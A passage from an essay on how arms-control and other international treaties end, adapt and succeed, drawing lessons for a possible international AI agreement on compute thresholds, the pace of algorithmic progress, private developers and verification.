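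The 1922 treaty dealt better with aircraft carriers, which were then new. It capped their total tonnage but classed all existing ones as "experimental", so a navy could replace them at any age. It also let each country build two larger carriers from hulls it would otherwise have scrapped, and the United States built the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* this way. Article XXI called for a conference after eight years to consider changes in technology.

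Under Article XXIII the treaty would last at least until 31 December 1936, and any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending it on the earliest possible date. The formal notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), gives no reason, and the treaty did not require one. Japan's ambassador, Saito, explained in a separate note (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*) that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, and all had refused.

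The US secretary of state pointed out that the treaty still had two years to run and offered to use them for talks (Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). Japan walked out of those talks in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France then signed a treaty without Japan that capped the size of ships but not of fleets. In November 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the size the old treaty allowed. The notice period had warned the other powers, but Japan's naval architects could work on the design throughout it.

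New technology and new types of ship complicated the treaty but did not end it. Japan left because it would no longer accept a smaller fleet than the other two, and many of its naval officers had resented the ratio from the start. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in 1930 after he accepted the London limits. Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause from an AI agreement, provided no outsider could catch up. Locking the parties in worked for 13 years, but Japan left at the first chance.

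### Missile defence, 1972–2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. The reasoning was that neither would risk starting a nuclear war if it could not block the other's retaliation. From 1974 each side could have one defended site with up to 100 interceptors. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

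The negotiators knew that lasers or some other technology might one day replace interceptor rockets. Article II defined a missile defence system by its purpose and added that such systems were "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. An agreed statement attached to the treaty required the two sides to discuss specific limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles".

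The dispute began after 1983, when President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included space weapons. In 1985 his administration claimed that the definition in Article II covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. On this reading, the United States could develop and test a laser in space, and had to hold discussions only before deploying one. On the traditional reading, the word "currently" meant that the definition also covered later inventions, so the ban on space-based systems applied to lasers too, and the agreed statement concerned only new kinds of equipment at the permitted land sites.

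The Soviet Union rejected the new reading, and so did Senator Sam Nunn after studying the negotiating record. Reagan insisted it was legally correct but kept the programme within the traditional reading, and Congress withheld money for tests that went beyond those limits. President Bill Clinton's administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993. Senators considering the INF Treaty in 1988 wanted to avoid a similar dispute, so the two governments confirmed in writing that the treaty covered missiles carrying future kinds of weapon.

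The ABM Treaty survived the dispute over lasers. It ended on 13 June 2002, after President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required by Article XV in December 2001. Bush wanted a defence against a few missiles from countries such as North Korea, and said the treaty hindered protection from "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", as Finke records. The planned system used interceptor rockets, a technology familiar to the negotiators of 1972, guided by much better sensors and computers. Nobody doubted that the treaty forbade using such rockets to defend the whole country.

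### Intermediate-range missiles, 1988–2019

Article XV of the INF Treaty let a party leave at six months' notice. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres and put it on display in January 2019, but the Americans refused to attend because they could not judge its range by looking at it. Inspectors might not have settled the dispute, but the treaty's right to inspect had lasted only 13 years and ended in 2001.

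Technology played a small part. Russia complained that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and that missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles.

China was never a party to the INF Treaty, and it had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States and Russia from having. Admiral Harry Harris, the US commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. The United States and Russia had invited other countries to join in 2007, without success. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after its withdrawal took effect in August 2019, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, within range of China.

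### New START, 2011–2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each (warheads for long-range missiles and bombers). Article XIV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* set a term of ten years and allowed an extension of up to five. The two governments extended the treaty by the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

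Under Article V, if a new kind of strategic weapon emerged, each side could only raise the matter in a joint commission. Russia has since developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo that the limits did not cover. President Vladimir Putin presented these weapons in 2018 as a response to the American exit from the ABM Treaty, so that exit may have made the next treaty harder to keep. His explanation was partly an excuse, because some of the research behind the weapons went back to Soviet times.

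Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump at first called this a good idea, but that his government never formally replied. After the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said it was being "grossly violated" (DW, 2026). Thomas DiNanno, the US official in charge of arms control, wanted a new agreement to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. He called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL, 2026).

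Nothing has replaced New START, so for the first time in more than half a century, no treaty caps the two largest nuclear arsenals (PBS, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, 2026). Russia's foreign minister told parliament in February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement had no timetable and, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), no steps towards limits on arsenals. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister,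 Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. But the five main nuclear powers have had a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

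### What ended these treaties?

| Treaty | Rule on ending | End | Likely main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval | At least until 1936, then two years' notice | 31 December 1936 | Japan's rejection of unequal limits |
| ABM | Unlimited, six months' notice | 13 June 2002 | Better interceptors, North Korea's missile programme, a president who favoured missile defence |
| INF | Unlimited, six months' notice | 2 August 2019 | Russia's missile, China's missiles outside the treaty |
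| New START | Ten years plus up to five | 5 February 2026 | Its end date, the war in Ukraine, China's growing arsenal |

Governments choose which reasons they give publicly for leaving a treaty, so we can check those reasons against times when the same problem existed and the treaty survived. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that its large radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty, but the United States stayed in. China was already building intermediate-range missiles in the 2000s, while the United States was still in the INF Treaty. President Barack Obama's administration accused Russia in 2014 of violating that treaty with a new missile but did not leave. Trump's administration left five years later over the same missile, although Russia had deployed it by then. Cheating and the actions of countries outside a treaty gave governments reasons to leave, but whether they left depended heavily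 on who was in office.

American law increases the effect of elections on treaties. A president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty of this kind but has been able to withdraw from one without Congress's approval. When 32 members of Congress sued Bush over his withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, the court dismissed the case. Joe Biden's administration extended New START two weeks after taking office, and five years later Trump let it expire.

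New technology was an important cause of the treaty's end only for the ABM Treaty, because the United States wanted to use that technology. Even perfect wording about lasers would not have kept Bush in the treaty, because he opposed its central ban.

### The exits of 2025 and 2026

No state had left the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines until five of Russia's neighbours did. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Their governments argued that Russia, which never joined, was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and that they might need mines to defend their own borders. New technology had little to do with the withdrawals, since anti-personnel mines are an old weapon.

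Article 20 of the convention requires six months' notice of withdrawal, and a state that is at war when the notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. This rule prevented Ukraine from leaving. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead, and other parties objected that the text does not allow suspension. The rule may have led Ukraine's neighbours to leave earlier, because a government that expects it might need mines in a war has to give notice at least six months before the war begins.

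The American withdrawals of 2026 were broader. The United States left the World Health Organization on 22 January and the Paris Agreement, for the second time, on 27 January. On 7 January Trump had also ordered withdrawal from 66 other international organisations and agreements, including the 1992 framework convention on climate change, which requires a year's notice and so could not be left before January 2027. These exits had little to do with new facts about health or the climate. The United States has joined or left the Paris Agreement with each change of president since 2017.

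### Does an easy exit weaken a treaty?

The World Health Organization's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress made its acceptance conditional on a right to leave at a year's notice. The organisation kept its largest funder for most of 78 years. The same condition then let one president take the country out. The case supports the theory that an exit right attracts members, though nobody can know whether Congress would have refused to join without it.

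Treaties with easy exits often keep their members. No state has left the Outer Space Treaty, which lets parties withdraw without giving a reason, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims have a withdrawal clause that no state has used. These cases show that a treaty can last even when its parties are free to leave, but they don't prove that easy exit is harmless, because drafters may offer it most freely where they expect nobody to use it.

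A treaty with an end date expires unless its parties extend it, whereas a permanent treaty with a withdrawal clause ends only if parties choose to leave. New START lapsed without either government giving notice of withdrawal. If it had been permanent, Trump would have had to decide to leave it. Perhaps he would have, but Putin's offer suggests that Russia was in no hurry to. But Russia had already stopped inspections and data exchanges, so a permanent New START might have survived mainly on paper.

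A limited term may be the only kind that a rising power will accept. Meyer's *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) analyses the concessions, including sunset and withdrawal clauses, that other states make to bring such a power into an agreement, and argues that weak agreements often become stricter later. China would have little reason to accept permanent limits that fixed its arsenal well below the American one, just as Japan came to reject its naval ratio. It might accept such limits for five years if it could then renegotiate from a stronger position, but the United States might refuse a short term for that reason.

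The 1995 decision to extend the NPT needed only a majority of the parties, so no nuclear-weapon state could end the treaty by withholding consent. A treaty between two countries can't use this method, since neither can outvote the other.

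## Do the lessons hold beyond the famous survivors?

Nearly all the regimes described so far are ones people remember because they lasted for decades or collapsed in public, so they are not a fair sample. A list of what the long-lived ones have in common can't show that those features made them last. If 30 of 40 old treaties hold regular meetings of their parties, meetings would look like a good way to make a treaty last. But if 30 of 40 treaties that ended had also held meetings, the comparison would give no sign that meetings helped.

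Drawing lessons only from agreements that survived is a form of selection bias, and scholars of international relations have been prone to it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) points out in *What kills international organisations?* that they wrote a great deal about why NATO outlived the Cold War but rarely compared it with alliances that had dissolved.

### Seven treaties and the rules they break

Adding some failures to the survivors helps a little. The table sets five treaties that are still in force beside two that ended.

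| Treaty | Consent needed for a formal change | Regular meetings | Notice needed to leave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Regulations | A conference, usually by consensus | Yes | One year, by leaving the ITU | In force, nine revisions since 1995 |
| Telephone rules (ITRs) | The same | No | One year, by leaving the ITU | In force, one revision since 1988 |
| Antarctic Treaty | All 29 consultative parties | Yes | No general right to leave | In force since 1961, never amended |
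| NPT | A majority that includes some 35 particular states | Yes | Three months | In force since 1970, never amended |
| Outer Space Treaty | A majority | No | One year | In force since 1967, never amended |
| ABM Treaty | Both parties | Yes | Six months | Amended in 1974, ended in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Both parties | Only on request | Six months | Ended in 2019 |

Easy amendment, regular meetings and long notice periods for withdrawal do not explain which of these treaties lasted. The NPT has lasted although it is hard to amend, and the parties to the Outer Space Treaty have never used its easy amendment procedure. The United States and the Soviet Union amended the ABM Treaty, reviewed it every five years and had a standing commission to discuss problems, but it still ended. The Outer Space Treaty has survived without any meetings of its parties. The NPT has outlasted the ABM Treaty even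 though it requires half as much notice of withdrawal.

Such cases disprove only a rule without exceptions. Regular meetings could still help most treaties, just as smoking is dangerous even though some smokers live to 95. The survivors and the failures also differ in more than their drafting. The five survivors have from dozens to nearly 200 parties, while the two failures were essentially bargains between two rival powers. Seven treaties are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of any clause.

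### How often do states update their treaties?

Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, studied 371 environmental agreements that three or more states concluded between 1945 and 2015. They counted a treaty as adapted if its parties had formally added a protocol or adopted an amendment. By the end of 2015, the parties had adapted about 38% of the treaties.

They used event history analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive. It estimates the hazard, which here is the chance that the parties update a treaty at a given moment if they haven't done so since the last update. Counting updates would be misleading because a treaty signed in 2010 had only five years to be updated. A hazard ratio of 2 means that a feature is associated with twice the hazard.

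Suppose a treaty has a 4% chance of an update each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one update is about 34%. A hazard ratio of 2 raises the yearly chance to 8% and the ten-year chance to about 57%. So doubling the hazard greatly increases the number of treaties that states update within ten years, but doesn't double it.

The table gives the hazard ratios for the main features after adjusting for the treaty's subject, number of signatories and other differences. "No clear effect" means that chance could easily have produced the result.

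| Feature of the treaty | All updates | Amendments only | Protocols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clause on amendments or additions | 2.1 | 5.2 | No clear effect |
| Regular meetings of government representatives | No clear effect | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Advisory committees or public participation | No clear effect | 0.4 | No clear effect |

The finding that regular meetings had no clear effect comes largely from one treaty. MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, has been updated more than any other treaty in the sample, and Laurens and colleagues recorded it as having no intergovernmental committee. When they removed extreme cases, regular meetings did have a clear effect. MARPOL in fact relies on a committee of the International Maritime Organization, so states do meet to keep it current.

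Whether states joined a treaty mattered more than most of its clauses. The hazard ratio for states failing to ratify was 26, but that compares a treaty that none of its original signatories ratified with one that all of them did. For a more ordinary gap of ten percentage points in the share that failed to ratify, the same estimate implies a hazard about 40% higher. A government that refuses to ratify shows the others that it does not think the bargain is good enough. China and India, for example, at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because it offered developing countries no money or technology, and the 1990 fund probably helped bring both in.

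New members can also upset a bargain. Ten countries, most of them interested in hunting whales, concluded the whaling convention in 1946. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no whaling industry, and they set the limits for commercial hunting to zero. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. The members had made the convention less durable by adapting it to new facts and opinions.

Drafters may include amendment clauses and schedule regular meetings because they already expect changes, as with the amendment procedures in Bélanger and Morin's survey. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether drafters in general should include them. *A springboard or a safeguard?* (Laurens 2024) shows that, among 1,137 environmental agreements, states with little in common wrote in more tools for adaptation than friendly states did, apparently to protect themselves against partners they didn't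 know well. About a quarter of the agreements had none of these tools, according to an earlier draft by Laurens. The 2023 study adjusts for differences in how signatories vote at the United Nations, which captures some of this distrust but probably not all of it.

Laurens, Hollway and Morin also did not examine whether updating a treaty was beneficial. They lacked data on decisions that the parties make without changing the text, so they left those out. States have never amended the 1996 convention on sea turtles in the Americas, for example, but have adopted many resolutions under it. By their measure the NPT has never adapted either, although the IAEA's inspectors have gained much wider powers since 1997.

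One example from Laurens and colleagues shows how hard it is to interpret a treaty that states have never changed. The 1977 convention on environmental modification bans states from using techniques such as artificial rain or earthquakes as weapons against one another, if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. Laurens and colleagues note that its parties have never adapted it, although new techniques have appeared. But Article II covers "any technique" for deliberately manipulating natural processes, the kind of broad wording Canfil recommends. The parties may have neglected the convention or had no need to change it.

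All 371 agreements concern the environment. The researchers chose this field partly because states use amendments and protocols more often there than elsewhere, which provided more updates to study. They think the results could apply to other subjects, since the treaties they studied range from fisheries to air pollution, but they recommend testing trade, investment and security treaties separately. The results are least likely to carry over to security treaties, because governments rarely fear that a rival will gain a military advantage by secretly breaching an agreement such as a wetlands convention.

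### Which international organisations die?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data cover security as well as the environment, but she studies organisations instead of treaties. She counts only bodies with a written charter, at least three member states and permanent staff. States created 561 such organisations between 1815 and 2006, and 216 of them, about two-fifths, had ceased to exist by 2016.

That figure overstates how often cooperation ends. An organisation counts as dead if another one replaces or absorbs it, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. Nearly half of the deaths happened this way, and only four organisations ended because their founding treaty expired. The count also includes any body that has done nothing for ten years. A treaty with no staff or budget can remain legally in force much longer than that, as the Kellogg-Briand Pact has.

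Deaths bunched around wars and other upheavals. From 1924 to 1928 no organisation died, whereas about a third did in the decade that began with the First World War. Organisations with technical tasks, such as setting standards, fared much better in wartime than the others:

| Period | Technical organisations that died | Other organisations that died |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | 11% | 46% |
| 1939–1949 | 16% | 38% |

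During the Great Depression, between 1929 and 1938, 29% of technical organisations ended, more than in either world war. But over the whole two centuries, security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that new organisations, small ones and those without strong central bodies were the most likely to die after a shock. Germany's withdrawal from several river commissions on 14 November 1936 allows a rare side-by-side comparison. The commissions for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube never met again, while the Rhine commission, founded in 1815, still operates. States had set up the other three in their existing form only after the First World War. This fits her finding about age but doesn't prove it, because the rivers also differed in which countries depended on them.

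Older organisations may die less often partly because the fragile ones have already died. If half of 100 new organisations are fragile, with a 50% chance of dying in each decade, and the other half are sturdy, with a 10% chance, we would expect 30 to die in the first decade. In the second, 17 of the remaining 70 would die (24%), and in the third about 10 of the remaining 53 (19%). The death rate falls even though no organisation has become safer. Age may also protect organisations, as governments build their own rules and offices around them, but we can't tell how much from the falling death rate alone.

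Size raises a similar problem, since a successful organisation attracts members. The link between size and survival is also partly a matter of definition, because a body with three members stops counting as an international organisation as soon as one leaves. Still, *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, and finds that major organisations die at a much lower rate than minor ones.

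The ITU is large, old and technical, so these results would predict its survival. That makes it a poor guide to what would happen to a new security organisation with a few members. The data are even less informative about the ABM, INF and New START treaties, because the definition excludes agreements between two countries.

Organisations often survive when members leave. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave. But organisations tended to survive when a region's most powerful state left, and many such states came back, often after reforms. This may be because powerful states can obtain changes by leaving or threatening to leave. They may also return only to organisations that were going to survive anyway. The data end in 2015, so they don't cover the much wider American withdrawals of 2026.

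### Do treaties achieve their aims?

The largest attempt to measure treaties' results is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues at York University's Global Strategy Lab in Canada. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases over ten years, went through 24,096 records, and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. His co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

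Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their parties intended. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction for environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime or security treaties. Some results were the opposite of what the parties intended. For example, the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights ratings and more child labour.

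Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* also compared four design features. Only sanctions, such as fines or expulsion, seemed to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no difference. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with non-members, fits this result. But governments may accept sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply, and then the sanctions would appear to cause compliance that would have happened anyway.

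The team had planned many of these comparisons in advance. Its published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, proposed comparing treaties by subject, enforcement and number of countries involved, so the researchers are less likely to have searched for striking differences after seeing the data.

The studies measured very different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the team combined them using z-statistics. A z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 therefore has the same z-statistic as an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. As a result, the combined results can suggest whether treaties had some effect, but not how large it was. A non-significant average can also hide individual successes, such as the Montreal Protocol, an environmental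 treaty whose parties phased out CFCs. In a policy brief, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may be understudied rather than ineffective.

The review also depends on the quality of the studies it combined, which other researchers had already criticised. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) used 94 statistical models from 16 published studies to test whether membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor affected things it had little or nothing to do with. Membership appeared to have a "significant" effect in 34% of cases, when chance alone should produce about 5% under the usual standard. The likely reason is that countries that join differ from those that don't in ways nobody has recorded. For example, a government that joins the WTO may be reforming its whole economy at the same time. The same error could explain part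 of the apparent success of the one group of treaties that Hoffman's team found effective.

*Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner, 2018) describes another way a treaty can get credit it doesn't deserve. The number of states that have ratified a treaty and measures of repression both change slowly from year to year, so they can appear connected when they aren't. That error makes human rights treaties look more effective than they are, so it can't explain why Hoffman's team found them ineffective. Other biases could make treaties look less effective than they are. States may negotiate treaties on problems that are getting worse, and monitors may uncover more abuse once a government has promised to stop it.

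Poirier reports that researchers found larger effects when they measured earlier. Hoffman adds that the effects were much smaller when researchers counted from ratification, and absent when they counted from a treaty's entry into force. Poirier suggests that the attention that negotiations attract may change behaviour more than the law later does. If so, a treaty could outlast its effect. The pattern may also mean that governments had already begun to change before they signed.

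Poirier reports that treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries seemed to work better than those with hundreds of participants. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that small organisations cease to exist more often. A small AI agreement might therefore work better while it lasted but be more likely to break up. The two findings come from different kinds of data, though, and both may reflect what small groups choose to cooperate on.

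Even a much better statistical study could not show whether some of the best-known treaties work, because too few comparable countries are outside them. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Only a handful of states are outside the NPT, and most of them may have stayed out because they wanted nuclear weapons.

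## How far does AI differ from what these treaties govern?

None of the treaties in those statistical studies governs AI, and neither do the NPT or the radio rules, so applying their lessons to AI relies on analogy. Critics of such analogies point out that AI changes faster than older technologies and is useful in almost every field. They add that private companies build it, people can copy it cheaply and inspectors would struggle to find it. The two leading AI powers are rivals, and governments disagree about how dangerous the technology is. These differences are real, but none of them undermines every lesson from the older treaties.

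### What the comparisons are good for

In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. None was a perfect match, and the best model for governing AI depends on how the technology develops.

| If AI turns out to be | Closest model, according to Vermeer |
|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive, and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor | Nuclear technology, with a broad international structure |
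| Low in risk | The internet |
| Very dangerous but easy to obtain | Genetic engineering |

Vermeer advises caution about copying the way governments handled encryption. The best precedent for governing a single AI ability could also change over time. At first, perhaps only a few giant companies can afford to train an AI system with some dangerous skill, and nuclear governance is the better guide. A few years later a university might be able to afford it, and the governance of genetic engineering would be the better guide.

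*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. It accepts most of the differences that critics list between AI and nuclear technology, but argues that a comparison can be useful without a close likeness, by supplying concepts, opening ambitious proposals to discussion, and showing what fails. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. Rivals would probably reject an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead for the same reason, even if software has little in common with uranium. This defence works better for lessons about bargaining than for lessons about technique, because whether inspectors could count AI models as they counted missiles depends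 on how alike the two are.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arsenals, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology. It concludes that agreements must adapt to technological change, and recommends that governing bodies have strong in-house technical expertise to track breakthroughs.

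The arrangements did not lack expertise, though. Wasil and colleagues cite New START, which had to deal with hypersonic weapons. It covered Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider, because the glider is launched on a type of missile the treaty already limited. It did not cover Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, although American experts knew what that was. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus, Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists. Technical experts can tell members that a list is out of date, but they cannot override a veto.

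### How quickly would a limit go out of date?

A compute threshold becomes looser over time even if nobody changes it, because developers keep finding better algorithms and training data and so need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If the number needed fell to a third of its previous level each year, then after four years, the usual interval between radio conferences, a developer could match the original ability with 1/81 of the operations.

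An estimate of threefold a year is probably too low. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, but that is based on the price of running models, not the computing used to train them.

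The table shows how many times looser a threshold would become during three of the waiting times in the older regimes.

| Time the threshold stays unchanged | Twofold a year | Tenfold a year | Fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (Montreal adjustment) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 21 months (typical SOLAS amendment) | 3.4 | 56 | 940 |
| 4 years (radio conference cycle) | 16 | 10,000 | 6.25 million |

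Estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given AI ability falls rest on weak data. Researchers often choose an ability, find the models that reached it, and measure how fast the computing used for those models fell. But developers rarely publish how much computing they used, and models soon score too high for the tests to distinguish them, so the result can depend on a handful of models. The ranges around the estimates that Epoch AI collected run from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold fall a year.

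Epoch AI also doubts that algorithms alone could have improved so much. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, yet tenfold yearly gains would imply a millionfold gain between them. Better data probably explains much of the gain. Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in a small run and 26 times less in a run thirty times as large. If that pattern holds, a small developer far below a threshold gains less than the table suggests.

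The pace has also increased since researchers collected most of this data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied the change at Anthropic, a leading AI company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research (Lorica, 2026).

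If overall progress has doubled, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, because the growth of computing power did not speed up to match. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the efficiency of methods must be growing perhaps 2.5 to 3 times faster than before. If the old rate was tenfold a year, 2.5 times faster means about 300-fold a year (10 to the power 2.5). The same reasoning with METR's lower figure of 1.4 gives roughly 40-fold to 60-fold. At those rates, a threshold would be 12 to 46 times looser by the time a Montreal-style adjustment took effect. These figures are extrapolated from one company, and nobody knows whether the pace will last.

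Nuclear inspectors have never faced this problem, because physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs. The IAEA has used the same figure, 8 kilograms, for decades. The speed of change in AI therefore badly weakens the lesson that regular conferences can keep technical limits current. Parties could let a technical board change the threshold every few months, or agree in advance on a schedule of cuts, but the schedule would depend on a guess at the pace of change, somewhere between twofold and several-hundredfold. Speed weakens the case for general wording much less, because a "toxic chemical" remains one however cheaply somebody makes it.

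### Private companies and general-purpose technology

According to *Architecture Without an Architect*, a few companies decide which advanced AI systems to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release them. Governments keep their power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. By contrast, governments built and owned nuclear weapons. But the radio company Marconi was private, and private companies also made CFCs, operate most satellites and run many of the chemical plants that the OPCW inspects. In those cases, governments made treaties with one another and then imposed the rules on companies through national law. Private ownership therefore makes AI more like radio or the CFCs covered by the Montreal Protocol than the nuclear weapons covered by the NPT.

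Governments may still find it harder to learn what AI companies know. In the ITU's study groups, companies help with the calculations because they want the frequencies. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. An international body could see more than the public does, but its members would include those competitors' home governments. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States once rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect proprietary information.

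Earlier treaties have also had to govern things with many uses. Radio serves broadcasters, airlines and armies, so the ITU allocates frequencies to kinds of use. Almost every industry needs toxic chemicals, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bases its restrictions on what a state intends to use them for. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) nevertheless judges AI harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on most of eight dimensions. The ratings are the author's opinion, but two of the reasons behind them are persuasive. First, chemical and biological weapons are unreliable and often work worse than conventional ones, so armies lost little by giving them up. Second, companies would keep developing AI for profit even if armies agreed to stop, and armies would keep developing it if companies slowed down.

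A purpose test is harder to apply to AI than to chemicals. Filling a bomb with chlorine is a separate physical act, but a model that plans deliveries might also plan air strikes with no visible change. This difficulty matters less for a ban on one particular use, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. *Architecture Without an Architect* reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who likewise doubts that states can ban AI techniques and sees more promise in red lines around particular uses.

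### Copies and inspectors

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could count the other side's missiles and watch it destroy them. A trained model is a file, so no inspector could be sure that a government had deleted every copy. A rival can also approximate a model without the file by training a smaller one to imitate it, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

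Vermeer finds that non-physical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. For example, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s, but people abroad could write or download it, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

However, nuclear knowledge leaked too, including to Soviet spies who penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, yet Vermeer counts only ten that have ever had it. States that knew how a bomb worked still had to get plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make and possible to monitor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that many researchers want advanced chips to play the same role for AI. That might work for a while, but if the computing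 needed for a given ability keeps falling tenfold a year, so will the number of chips a violator has to hide.

The worst precedent on inspection is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party. Other governments learned the programme's scale from defectors. The Convention is still in force, so a treaty can last even when inspection is difficult, but it may not achieve its purpose. An AI agreement that nobody could check might, like the Kellogg-Briand Pact, remain in force without preventing what it bans.

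Rivals have sometimes accepted intrusive checks. Wasil and colleagues describe how START I let inspectors stay around the clock at certain missile facilities and search any vehicle big enough to carry a banned item. The METR assessment is a small sign that outsiders can learn something useful inside an AI company, although METR was there by invitation and its access was restricted. The data centres that train the largest models are big and use a lot of electricity, so they are easier to find than a biological laboratory.

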